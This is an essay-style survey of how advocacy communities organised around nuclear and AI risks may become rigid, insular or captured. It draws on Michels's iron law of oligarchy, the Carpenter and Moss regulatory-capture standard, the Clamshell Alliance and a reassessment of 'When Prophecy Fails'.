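# Rigidity, insularity and capture in communities organised around technological risks

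## What rigidity, insularity and capture mean

A risk-focused advocacy community consists of the groups, experts, funders and supporters who organise to reduce the danger of a particular technology. The best-known ones formed around nuclear weapons, nuclear power and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Critics have accused such communities of rigidity (hardening in structure or belief), insularity (closing themselves off) and capture (coming to serve the institutions they meant to change). People use these words loosely, and mostly about organisations other than their own, so much of the work in assessing an accusation is specifying what would make it true.

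Such a community includes several kinds of organisation. Protest groups, such as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, depend on numbers. Scientists' associations depend on their members' expertise, and think tanks need officials to read what they write. Evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR for AI models, test a technology for dangerous properties and often need the developer's cooperation. Funders pay for much of this work. More unusually, some people who are worried about a technology set up companies to build it themselves, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did.

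### The three communities in outline

The nuclear weapons community is the oldest. In 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Mass protest followed in the late 1950s and again in the early 1980s, when American campaigners called for a "freeze" on new weapons. Between these waves of protest, experts helped to persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit anti-ballistic missiles by treaty in 1972. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats these experts as a precedent for AI researchers and calls them an epistemic community, political scientists' term for a network of professionals whose recognised expertise gives them a claim to advise on policy.

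Opposition to nuclear power grew in the late 1960s and the 1970s. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split the agency up in 1974. Reactor accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) each renewed the debate over nuclear power.

AI safety is much younger. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described a "nascent research community" that had no conference of its own and met in workshops at the large machine-learning conferences. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and governments began to set up AI safety institutes. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) interviewed researchers in AI safety and the neighbouring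 field of AI ethics, one of whom said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

### The terms and what resembles them

Rigidity is a failure to change structure, methods or beliefs when evidence or circumstances give good reason to. (The classic claim about structure is Robert Michels's "iron law", that organisations end up under the control of a few leaders.) Making the same demand for forty years is weak evidence of rigidity by itself, because the evidence and circumstances that bear on the demand may not have changed. Rigidity is easier to judge if the group wrote down in advance what would change its mind, since an outsider can then check whether that has happened. Otherwise the outsider has to reconstruct the group's reasons from old pamphlets and testimony.

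A community is insular when it relies on insiders for collaborators, information and criticism more than its specialised work requires. Reactor physicists mostly cite other reactor physicists, but that alone doesn't make them insular. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Any specialism has close-knit networks and jargon. The reliance on reputation is more worrying, because people can accept a colleague's work on the strength of their good name instead of checking it.

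*Studying People to Study AI* reported that AI safety and AI ethics have different methods but aligned goals, and that the barrier between the fields is access to people and knowledge. If so, specialisation does not explain the whole gap. However, the findings come from interviews with people about their own fields, and those who agree to such interviews may well already favour closer ties between the fields. Closeness within a community also has its uses. *Activism by the AI Community* counts coherence among the things that make a body of experts persuasive, so a community that opens itself up may lose some influence.

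Co-optation means absorbing critics, or their language, into an institution without granting the substance of what they asked for. The sociologist Philip Selznick introduced the idea to organisation theory in his 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal development agency. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), drawing on Selznick, describes it as leaders inviting others to share power while keeping their own entrenched power. Compromise can look identical from outside, since in both cases the critics are included and end up asking for less. The difference is whether they got anything of substance in return, which can be a matter of degree. Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen, in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), followed the American community mediation movement, which began in the late 1970s as an alternative to the courts and over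 25 years grew into an uneven partnership with them.

Capture occurs when an outside party's influence redirects an organisation's decisions towards that party's interests and away from the organisation's stated purpose. Honest persuasion can also change decisions, and James Kwak, a law professor who studied American bank regulators, distinguished it from capture by how the influence works. Argument and evidence are generally accepted as ways for an interest group to exert influence. But Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, named three other channels: people adopt positions more readily from those they see as members of their own group, from those of higher status, and from those in their social circle. In one experiment he cites, players offered more money to people who had been given "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. He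 also describes a bank regulator's employee, stationed inside a large financial institution, who told a visiting executive "No, I'm one of you" when the executive mistook the employee for one of the new consumer-protection officials.

Kwak calls this cultural capture and acknowledges that it is hard to prove. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he wrote that the difficult part was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he fully conceded the problem of identifying it, writing that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to produce them.

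### A dropped demand

Suppose a small group called Lantern has campaigned for five years for a moratorium on a new type of reactor. Its leaders meet ministry officials three times. Afterwards, Lantern drops that demand and asks for stricter inspections instead. The public sees only these events, which are consistent with every explanation of the change.

Dropping the demand for a moratorium would be learning if Lantern had always based it on one fault, say a cooling valve that failed in tests, and officials produced new tests in which the valve held. Engineers without ties to the ministry should have checked those tests, and Lantern should have told its members what changed its mind. In that case, keeping the demand with no other reason for it would have been rigid. Dropping the demand would be compromise if Lantern still thought the moratorium right, said so openly, and gave it up in exchange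 for inspectors with the legal power to shut a plant, even if members thought that a poor bargain. If the inspectors lacked that power, and Lantern was left with a seat on an advisory panel and a minister who had adopted its slogans, the trade would look like co-optation.

To show capture, one needs evidence that the decision came from the ministry's influence rather than the merits. Suppose the ministry pays for Lantern's research, and the minutes show that an official mentioned the grant's renewal date and that the director then argued for dropping the demand before anyone had seen the new tests. Suppose too that Lantern later softens its positions on waste and licensing, each time after a similar conversation. That would be a strong case for capture. Capture is harder to identify if there was no grant or hint, but the staff came to like the officials, enjoyed being the sensible ones, and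 began to find the moratorium embarrassing. They would sincerely report that the arguments had convinced them.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The valve tests may be sound, and the grant may also have mattered. In that case, outsiders may have no way to tell whether Lantern would have dropped the demand without the grant.

### The Carpenter and Moss standard

The strictest test for capture comes from work on regulatory capture, the capture of a public regulator, usually by the industry it regulates. Philip Wallach, reviewing that work in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, called capture "a rather undisciplined political idea". Daniel Carpenter and David Moss had set out to discipline it. As Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it, capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards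 the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. A single dropped rule would not qualify. Anyone who alleges capture should be able to show:

- a defeasible account of the public interest, which means one definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from the public interest, so described, and towards the special interest;
- action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

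Showing that an industry had a motive to influence a rule and benefited from it is not enough to prove capture. An industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, by somebody's mistake, or because the rule serves everyone. For decades, scholars have quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to take the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that Olney predicted this. The case they come closest to proving fully is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, but even there they find proof of the airlines' intent and action elusive. They accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common.

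They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the special interest reduces the good a regulator does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely.

Only some of this carries over to advocacy groups, and the standard for judging capture changes most. A regulator has a statute, which Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, treats as one measure of the public interest. An advocacy group has no statute and is entitled to be partisan. In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), Lawrence Lessig instead measures diversion against the institution's own purpose, whatever that is, so his definition applies to the Mafia as well as the Church. This makes the test usable for advocacy groups, but a finding of capture then no longer implies that the public lost anything.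 If a group's aims were foolish, the public might benefit from its capture. A purpose such as "make AI safe" is also so broad that almost any decision fits it, so in practice one has to judge a group by its more specific commitments, and allow that it may have revised those for good reasons.

A shift is also harder to establish. Regulators publish rules and keep records of who lobbied them, whereas a small campaign may leave only press releases. A donor who gives to groups that already agree with it has not shifted any of them, though it may have changed which views the field hears most. (Megan Ming Francis's term "movement capture" covers the case where private funders do redirect an activist organisation's agenda.)

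The last criterion is intent, which Carpenter and Moss require even for cultural capture. Lessig keeps a version of it, since he counts only influence that others use strategically. For advocacy groups it seems better to drop the requirement, because a ministry or donor can do just as much damage to a group's purpose without meaning to. More groups will then count as captured, so the evidence that the outside party caused the change has to be correspondingly stronger.

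### Why risk fields are hard cases

All these tests assume that someone can tell whether a group's warnings were right, which is unusually difficult when disasters are rare. The physicist Alvin Weinberg worked through the nuclear case in *Science and Its Limits* in the mid-1980s. If a reactor core melts with probability $p$ in any one reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), the chance of $n$ reactor-years without a melt is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. By then, the world's light-water reactors, the most common type, had run for about 1,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melt. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of going that long without a melt would be about 22 per cent. Weinberg could therefore be only 78 per cent confident that the rate was lower than that.

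The official estimate, from Norman Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, was far lower, with a median of 1 in 20,000. By the same arithmetic, it would take some 60,000 reactor-years without a melt to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that, or 120 years with 500 reactors running.

A campaigner might put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and an engineer at 1 in 20,000. On the engineer's figure, there was a 93 per cent chance of no melt in the 1,500 reactor-years after Three Mile Island, so that period favours the engineer by about four to one, and the campaigner should move somewhat. But Three Mile Island happened after only 700 reactor-years. The full record, with one melt in 2,200 reactor-years, favours the campaigner by about five to two. Whether the campaigner is steadfast or rigid therefore depends on whether the count includes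 the accident. Weinberg noted that the damaged reactor differed from those Rasmussen had analysed, which is a fair reason to discount it, but also one that would suit a defender of the industry.

A run of good luck can mislead even people who work directly with a technology. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists those successes among the reasons engineers neglected warnings before the final flight. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still complete nine flights 39 per cent of the time.

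A warning is harder to assess when people act on it. If it leads engineers to build safer reactors, the probability of an accident, $p$, falls, and we would then expect few accidents, just as we would if the warning had been false. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires more than an accident count. It requires evidence from near misses and records of what the designers changed and why.

There is even less data on nuclear war, since there is only one world to observe. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent each year, the chance of having none between 1945 and 2026 would still be about 44 per cent. There is no record from which to estimate the rate of the catastrophe that the AI safety community fears most, a permanent loss of human control. Weinberg called such cases, where the probability of an event is itself highly uncertain, "trans-science".

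Some estimates of accident risk come from people with a stake in the technology. Weinberg, who explained how little the accident-free years proved, directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government nuclear laboratory, from 1955 to 1973, and held or shared a patent on the first light-water reactor. That gives him a motive, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard a motive establishes nothing, and anyone can check his arithmetic. Other figures are harder to check. Areva, a French reactor manufacturer, told a British regulator to expect each reactor of its new design to suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years. Confirming that from experience would take nearly five million reactor-years without such an accident. Anyone who doubts the figure has to dispute the modelling behind it, and many of the people able to do so are employed by reactor companies or the state.

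## Oligarchy and fixed procedure in movement organisations

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a group's warnings are right, but they can usually find out who runs it, how long those people have stayed and how it makes decisions. The classic argument that leadership and decision-making go wrong in a predictable way comes from the German sociologist Robert Michels, in a 1911 book published in English as *Political Parties*. Michels had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907, and he argued that the party, which promised to make the German state democratic, could not keep itself democratic. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes the SPD as the first socialist party in the world with a million members, and grants that much of what Michels wrote still rings true.

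### Michels's argument, premise by premise

Michels argues in *Oligarchy*, an extract from the book, that workers have to organise because they are defenceless on their own. But a thousand members can hardly meet regularly to debate their business, and ten thousand cannot do so at all, so they appoint delegates. They usually begin by restricting what the delegates can do. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win election and could not negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, a review of research on Michels, note that such restrictions usually cancel the benefits of delegating, so members drop the restrictions.

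Online voting has removed part of the difficulty, since members no longer need to meet in a hall. But somebody still has to draft the question, and few members will read the background papers for every decision. The premise holds for large organisations but barely applies to small ones. Drochon's *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy* cites an estimate that members can share power equally only in groups of fewer than 1,000.

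Delegates then learn things that other members do not know, such as the budget, the law and the rules of debate. In the SPD they also controlled the party's newspapers. The party opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train its officials. Of the 141 students Michels counted in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it straight after the course and 40 went back to manual work. The claim about expertise is probably the soundest part of Michels's argument, because an official's knowledge grows with every year in the post and makes the official harder to replace. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, agreed that expertise gives power but denied that the power runs only one way. In a letter of December 1910, which Drochon discusses, he observed that his shoemaker dominated him by knowing how to make boots, while he dominated the shoemaker by paying for them. SPD members likewise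 had power over their officials, because they paid them and could vote.

Members also have to accept rule by a few leaders, and Michels thought they were glad to. He estimated that between a tenth and a thirtieth of such parties' voters were enrolled members, and that far fewer came to meetings. He attributed members' willingness to be led partly to national character (Germans had "a profound instinct for discipline"), which is not evidence. His experience was also narrow. He had been active in Marburg, where the small local branch consisted mostly of artisans and independent craftsmen, many of them printers who, according to Drochon, tended to defer to university men. Weber told him that workers in the big cities were more defiant. Members may also have stayed away from meetings because they were content with their leaders and saw little reason to spend an evening in committee.

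Once leaders hold paid posts, they want to keep them. A worker who has become a full-time official cannot easily go back to the factory. Michels thought leaders defended their posts in ways that looked democratic, especially by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian Chamber of Deputies resigned because they disagreed with party members about a general strike, and the voters re-elected all but three. Some self-interest of this kind is hard to doubt, but it does not determine what leaders do with their posts. If the members are militant and a rival is waiting, the safe course for an incumbent is to be militant as well.

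Michels nevertheless expected leaders whose livelihoods depended on the organisation to be cautious. They would put its survival first and avoid anything that might provoke the state into breaking it up. Sociologists call the result goal displacement, in which keeping the organisation going replaces its original purpose. Michels used this idea to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War.

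Robert Michels's famous summary, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", is stronger than the German original, which, as Drochon points out, refers only to a tendency to oligarchy. Michels at first thought that education and competition between parties would restrain this tendency. By 1925 he had dropped the passage listing these remedies, and he became a supporter of Mussolini.

### Control by a few

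Michels argued that a few leaders end up in lasting control of an organisation and that the organisation loses its radical aims. He treated these as one conclusion, but either can happen without the other. Much of the research since has focused on the claim about control.

The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in the 1950s. It had two lasting parties that competed for office, and leaders lost elections fairly often. Tolbert and Hiatt list the study's explanations. Members could force a referendum and elected their officers directly. Officers earned little more than printers did, so losing an election was not a financial disaster. Printers also worked odd hours, so they socialised with one another and talked about union politics. All this rested on events early in the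 union's history that had made open opposition respectable. Since these features occurred together in one union, nobody can say how much each contributed, or whether the rules would have worked without the friendships. The case proves that a large organisation can avoid oligarchy, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

Estimating how often organisations become oligarchies requires a common measure across many of them. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill (2014) studied wikis, which are websites that volunteers write and edit together. They analysed every edit from 2004 to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia, a commercial host. They treated administrators, the users with formal authority, as the leaders.

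As wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. The odds of an appointment were 19 per cent lower for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in registered contributors, assuming the analysis used natural logarithms. A 1 per cent increase in registered contributors was also associated with 3 per cent more administrative edits by administrators, holding total administrative editing constant. The same increase was associated with administrators reversing 5 per cent more contributions by experienced users, holding those users' total editing constant.

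The last two effects cannot stay this large over much growth. If administrators' share of administrative editing rose 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in accounts, it would be eight times as large once accounts had doubled, which is impossible if it started above an eighth. The directions of the effects are more credible, and they fit Michels's claim about control. A mature wiki may need few new administrators, but that would not explain why the existing ones do more of the work.

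Shaw and Hill treat the reversed edits as a sign that leaders' aims had diverged from members'. This is a weaker inference, since an administrator may reverse an edit simply because it is bad. Their results are also averages, and some of the wikis looked much more democratic than others. Still, the contributors were volunteers, so salaries did not keep administrators in place. Arriving early and knowing how things work may be enough to keep someone in that position.

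### Losing radical aims

Even if a few people control an organisation, it may not become cautious. Weber's letter cited the Jacobins of the French Revolution, whose power had been far from conservative. The Bolsheviks soon provided another example when their party, controlled by a small group of professional revolutionaries, carried out a revolution in 1917. Michels replied in the preface to his second edition that Bolshevism was not a democratic movement, which may be true but does not show that oligarchs grow cautious.

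A democratic organisation can also be cautious because its members are cautious. Michels assumed that the workers were revolutionary and that their leaders had let them down. Drochon reads the SPD's turn from pursuing revolution to improving living conditions as matching what its rank and file wanted. If so, the party's moderation is evidence that its leaders responded to their members' wishes.

In 1966 Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that no iron law makes movement organisations more conservative or preoccupied with their own survival. They argued that these organisations also respond to public sentiment, to other groups in the same movement and to their own successes and failures. An organisation could decline, split or merge, but it could also adopt a more radical programme or become more democratic internally. Their paper set out conditions for change but did not count how often each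 outcome occurred, so it is a good argument against an iron law but shows little about how strong the tendency is.

The March of Dimes, an American charity, is a standard example of goal displacement. It began in the 1930s and spent some twenty years raising money for polio research. By the time a vaccine arrived in the 1950s, the charity had full-time staff, long-term contracts and a great deal of skill in managing volunteers. It turned to birth defects instead of closing. Tolbert and Hiatt remark that studies of this kind hint at leaders' self-interest but usually don't claim it explicitly. The charity's history fits a sensible decision to reuse a working organisation at least as well, and the charity did not abandon polio before the vaccine existed. To show displacement, one would want evidence that the leaders chose the new cause to keep their jobs.

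American trade unions had long looked like better evidence for Michels, since many had stopped recruiting and settled into serving existing members. Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, compared local unions that had returned to radical goals and confrontational tactics with locals that had changed little. The changed locals had gone through a political crisis that brought in new leaders. Their leaders included people with experience of activism outside the labour movement, who saw the unions' decline as a reason to do things differently. The parent union had also pressed for change.

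This study compares a small number of locals after the event, and a Scholars Strategy Network summary of the research (2013) stresses that the shift is difficult as well as possible. A national headquarters that pushes a local into militancy is using the kind of power Michels complained of, so radical aims can return while a few people remain in control. *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization, The DeMReV Model of Union Renewal* (2018), which extends Voss and Sherman's model, puts more weight on the members. It treats democracy as a key to reform and expects entrenched leaders to resist it. Dimick, in *Revitalizing Union Democracy*, asks whether the core doctrines of American labour law obstruct democracy within unions. If they do, some of what looks like a law of organisation comes from one country's statutes and courts.

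Professional leadership has benefits too. Suzanne Staggenborg, whose research Tolbert and Hiatt review, found that it could help keep a movement from dissolving completely, even where it made the movement more conservative. A group that becomes more cautious but survives may do more for its cause than if it had stayed uncompromising and broken up. In William Gamson's study of American protest groups, centralised, bureaucratic organisation was associated with success.

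### The Clamshell Alliance

A movement with little hierarchy can also become rigid. The Clamshell Alliance, which opposed the construction of a nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, had almost no hierarchy, and its egalitarian rules nearly paralysed it. For *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, Downey (1986) attended the group's meetings and a protest as an ethnographer in 1978 and 1979, and interviewed former members in 1982.

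The Alliance formed in July 1976. Its model was the protest at Wyhl in West Germany, where 28,000 people had forced their way onto a reactor site in 1975 and occupied it for more than a year, which led to the plant's cancellation. The Alliance tried twice to occupy the Seabrook site that August, and police arrested 18 people the first time and 180 the second. On 30 April 1977 a much larger group tried again, and police arrested 1,414 people. The protesters refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armories for two weeks. They showed strong solidarity and made their decisions by consensus, and the governor eventually agreed to release them on favourable terms. About three dozen similar groups formed around the country within a year.

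The Alliance valued consensus for political as well as practical reasons. Its members believed that industry and government used nuclear power to dominate ordinary citizens, and they did not want to repeat that domination among themselves. One former member told Downey that the success of the process "was sort of a goal". Meetings had a facilitator instead of a chair, and a "vibes-watcher" who monitored the mood and whether men were doing all the talking.

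A major decision needed agreement at local, regional and Alliance-wide level. Spokespersons from 13 regions took local views to a monthly Coordinating Committee but could not make decisions themselves, so an Alliance-wide decision through the committee took at least two months. Members with mild doubts could stand aside, but one member with a serious, principled objection could block a decision for the whole organisation.

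A consensus rule that lets any member block a proposal gets harder to satisfy as a group grows. Suppose each member independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking a proposal. The chance that none of $n$ members blocks it is $0.999^n$, which is 86 per cent for a group of 150, 37 per cent for 1,000 and less than 1 per cent for 5,000. Real objections are not independent, and discussion can resolve many of them, but it takes time. Weeknight meetings of local groups ran for three or four hours, and members spoke of "consensus by attrition", which favoured those who stayed to the end.

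The crisis came over a fourth occupation, planned for June 1978. By May, more than 5,000 people had completed the training. The state, hoping to avoid mass arrests, then offered the site for a legal three-day rally. There was no time to put the offer through the full process. The Coordinating Committee feared that the Alliance would lose its remaining support among nervous local landowners if it refused, so the committee accepted on everyone's behalf. More than 20,000 people came, making the rally by far the Alliance's largest action at Seabrook. Many members were furious and accused the committee of elitism and of subverting the process. They also complained that the rally had done nothing visible to stop construction.

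At a congress in January 1979, members of the Alliance considered 55 proposals and passed none. More than 150 of them met again in Worcester, Massachusetts, in March, for a weekend to repair the organisation. The main proposal was to let an 80 per cent majority decide when consensus had hopelessly failed. After someone calculated that this would allow 30 people in the room to be overruled, members raised the threshold to 90 per cent. After more than two hours of debate, the facilitator asked for formal objections. Five people raised their hands, and one by one they agreed to have their concerns recorded without blocking the proposal. It therefore passed by consensus, and people cheered and hugged one another.

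The relief lasted about three months. One faction wanted to cut through the fences at the next occupation and wear helmets and gas masks. Others thought that cutting fences was violent and that the equipment would invite police violence. Neither side could reach the required 90 per cent. In June 1979 the Alliance let the faction go ahead as a separate body, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which adopted a 75 per cent rule. That October, 400 police officers drove off its 3,000 occupiers with water cannon, tear gas and clubs. In May 1980 a force of 900 repelled 1,800 occupiers. Meanwhile the Alliance drew only several hundred people to a rally and fell into debt. Both groups had stopped meeting by early 1982.

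The Alliance was rigid in 1978. Its rules offered no legitimate way to answer an offer with a deadline, so the committee could not respond in time without breaking them. But the members recognised the fault and amended the rule within about nine months. The Coalition's record also suggests that consensus was not the reason the protests failed to stop the plant. The Coalition required much less agreement to make decisions and still could not get past the police. In 1977 the authorities had allowed protesters onto the site and then set high bail, two mistakes that many members did not expect them to repeat.

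The sociologist Steven Barkan offered a different explanation in 1979. The Alliance was too small to threaten serious disruption, so it needed public support, and the tactics that won public support strained the group's solidarity. Downey replies that the group posed little threat because of the tactics it had chosen, and that it had chosen them for what they meant to its members. If that is right, some members who defended consensus were faithful to one of the group's purposes at the expense of another. Calling them rigid assumes that stopping the plant should have come first. Downey also calls the case extreme. That makes the mechanism easy to see, but it is a reason not to generalise about how often the mechanism operates.

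### Leaders whom nobody appointed

An organisation that recognises no leaders may still have them. Jo Freeman, a political scientist and activist, argued this about the American women's liberation movement in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay of the early 1970s. She wrote that any group that lasts develops a structure, whether formal or informal. In an informal structure, friends who talk between meetings arrive with their minds made up, while newcomers cannot work out how the group makes decisions. The group cannot dismiss these friends because it never appointed them. Freeman proposed giving named people specific tasks, holding them answerable to the group, rotating the posts and sharing information widely.

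The Worcester congress partly supports this. According to Downey, many people arrived already committed to the 80 per cent rule, but campaigning for it openly would not have been "proper process". The working group therefore spent until after midnight going through every alternative and produced nearly the same proposal. In the final debate, the vibes-watcher pointed out that 23 men and only 7 women had spoken. None of this proves that a clique ran the Alliance, and the meeting raised the threshold against the wishes of those who had wanted 80 per cent. The breakaway Coalition is closer to what Freeman described, because a small group took over the planning and simply announced the 75 per cent rule.

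Formal structure does not guarantee control from the top either. Freeman later observed, in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations* (1979), that most movements are not subject to hierarchical control, so a leader or committee does not always decide what they do. Small collectives can also last without delegating. Joyce Rothschild-Whitt's research, which Tolbert and Hiatt summarise, found that enduring collectives rotated jobs, shared expertise and selected members with similar values. Selecting for similar values makes consensus easier but risks making the collective sect-like.

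### Organisations without voting members

Most AI safety organisations have staff, a board and donors, but no voting members. Campaign groups that recruit the public, such as PauseAI, are the exception. Michels's argument about size therefore explains little about most of these organisations. Nobody delegated power to the director of a think tank with thirty employees. The founders set it up to be controlled by a few people, so that control breaks no promise of internal democracy. His points about knowledge and self-interest can still apply, because a director who knows far more than the board, and whose career depends on the organisation, may become hard to replace or contradict.

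Business corporations offer a closer parallel than the SPD. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that shareholders had lost control of large American companies to managers. Shareholders elected the board, but they usually just approved candidates whom managers had chosen and the existing board had nominated. Tolbert and Hiatt compare this argument with Michels's and review later research. Companies whose chief executive also chairs the board tend to pay executives more, and studies have linked the arrangement to fraudulent reporting. Chief executives who rose through the company are less likely to lose their jobs. Studies disagree on whether companies perform better when owners keep control.

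A charity lacks some of the checks that a company has. It has no share price to reveal poor performance, and no rival can buy it and dismiss the management. Many charity boards also choose their own successors. Donors can still stop giving, and staff with scarce skills can leave, but a threat to leave can also protect a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to resign. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. This fits Michels's view that a leader's power comes mainly from being indispensable. But OpenAI is a developer and a very unusual organisation, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary safety charities.

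Data on how long leaders stay and how many organisations share directors would help in assessing oligarchy across the field. Shared directors matter because Michels's early remedy for oligarchy was competition between groups of leaders. Twenty small organisations under separate control can check one another even if each has a single dominant leader. That protection weakens if the same few people sit on most of the boards.

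There seems to be little systematic evidence on either point. Some would be easy to collect, because American charities have to name their directors and senior officers in public tax filings. But many of the organisations are so young that a founder still being in charge is no sign of entrenchment. A shared director might spread one set of opinions across several organisations, or might be the only person on each board who knows enough to challenge the staff. Board minutes could help to show which is true, but charities seldom publish them.

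## When a community's view of a danger stops changing

An organisation can replace its leaders at every election and never change its main demand, for several reasons. Staff may keep the campaign going mainly because it pays them, a form of goal displacement. Members may be ignoring evidence that ought to change their minds. Or the demand may rest on a value, such as the belief that nobody should leave dangerous waste to people who cannot consent to it, and a lower accident rate is no reason to abandon that value.

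It helps to ask members what would change their position. A person who opposes reactors because they might melt down should be able to name a meltdown rate low enough to accept. Someone who opposes them for the sake of future generations may truthfully answer that no rate would be low enough, but should still accept what the figures show about the downsides of closing reactors. If the position changes mainly when the funding does, goal displacement is the more likely explanation. Campaigners are hard to classify because most have several reasons at once, and some switch to another when the first becomes hard to defend.

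### Finding a new goal

David Sills, a sociologist who studied the March of Dimes's volunteers in the 1950s, wrote of a "succession" of goals. "Succession" seems a better word than "displacement" for the charity's turn from polio to birth defects, because "displacement" implies that an organisation neglected a purpose that still needed its work.

A succession can still be a mistake. Donors could have given their money to another charity, so the change made sense only if the March of Dimes was better at fighting birth defects than whoever would otherwise have received it. Its volunteers and its experience of paying for medical research make that plausible. It also announced the change, so donors who disliked the new cause could leave. If it had instead exaggerated what remained of polio to keep raising money, that would have been displacement, even though its stated goal would have stayed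 the same.

Groups that warn of rare disasters are more exposed to this temptation. Falling polio cases showed doctors that the vaccine was working, but nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented. German anti-nuclear groups had to decide whether to disband when the country's last reactors closed in April 2023. Some kept campaigning about where to put the waste and against the uranium plant at Gronau and the fuel factory at Lingen, which the phase-out had left open. Campaigners had been fighting on these issues long before 2023, so the fact that they continued is poor evidence of displacement.

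### What happened when the prophecy failed

People who claim that believers hold firmly to their beliefs when events refute them usually cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. According to the book, the group had shunned recruits before the date. When neither saucers nor flood arrived, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had called off the disaster, and her followers began eagerly spreading the word.

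In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophesied date. Charles Laughead, Martin's most active follower, had published her prophecy in a flying-saucer magazine, and the researchers' own notes describe believers "working on" visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, the group dissolved. Martin told another magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.

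The most damaging evidence concerns Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry". On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure, walked out and asked Laughead for help with his doubts. Laughead replied with a speech that included the words "I can't afford to doubt", which Riecken took as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood, so nobody can tell what the group would have done without him.

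Kelly's evidence that belief died out is weaker. Much of it is that Martin's followers were later silent about the prophecy. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, for example, and none defends it. People can stop mentioning an embarrassing belief without giving it up, and Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. But later research on other groups also counts against the book. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not increase recruitment and sometimes reduced it. Two influential reviews had concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones, and that several of the reviews' examples had in fact collapsed.

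The 1956 study therefore gives no reason to expect a risk community to become more fervent when a forecast fails. (Laboratory experiments on cognitive dissonance, the theory Festinger drew from the case, are a separate matter.) Martin and the Laugheads gave up the dated prediction but still believed in messages from extraterrestrials, the outlook that had produced it. Whether a risk community can reasonably keep its outlook after a failed forecast depends on how strongly the outlook implied the forecast.

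### The case against nuclear power

Opposition to nuclear power is a better test, because opponents mostly kept their conclusion even as the case for nuclear power changed. When the movement formed, few people worried about carbon dioxide. By the 1990s governments were negotiating to cut carbon dioxide emissions, and reactors emit almost none.

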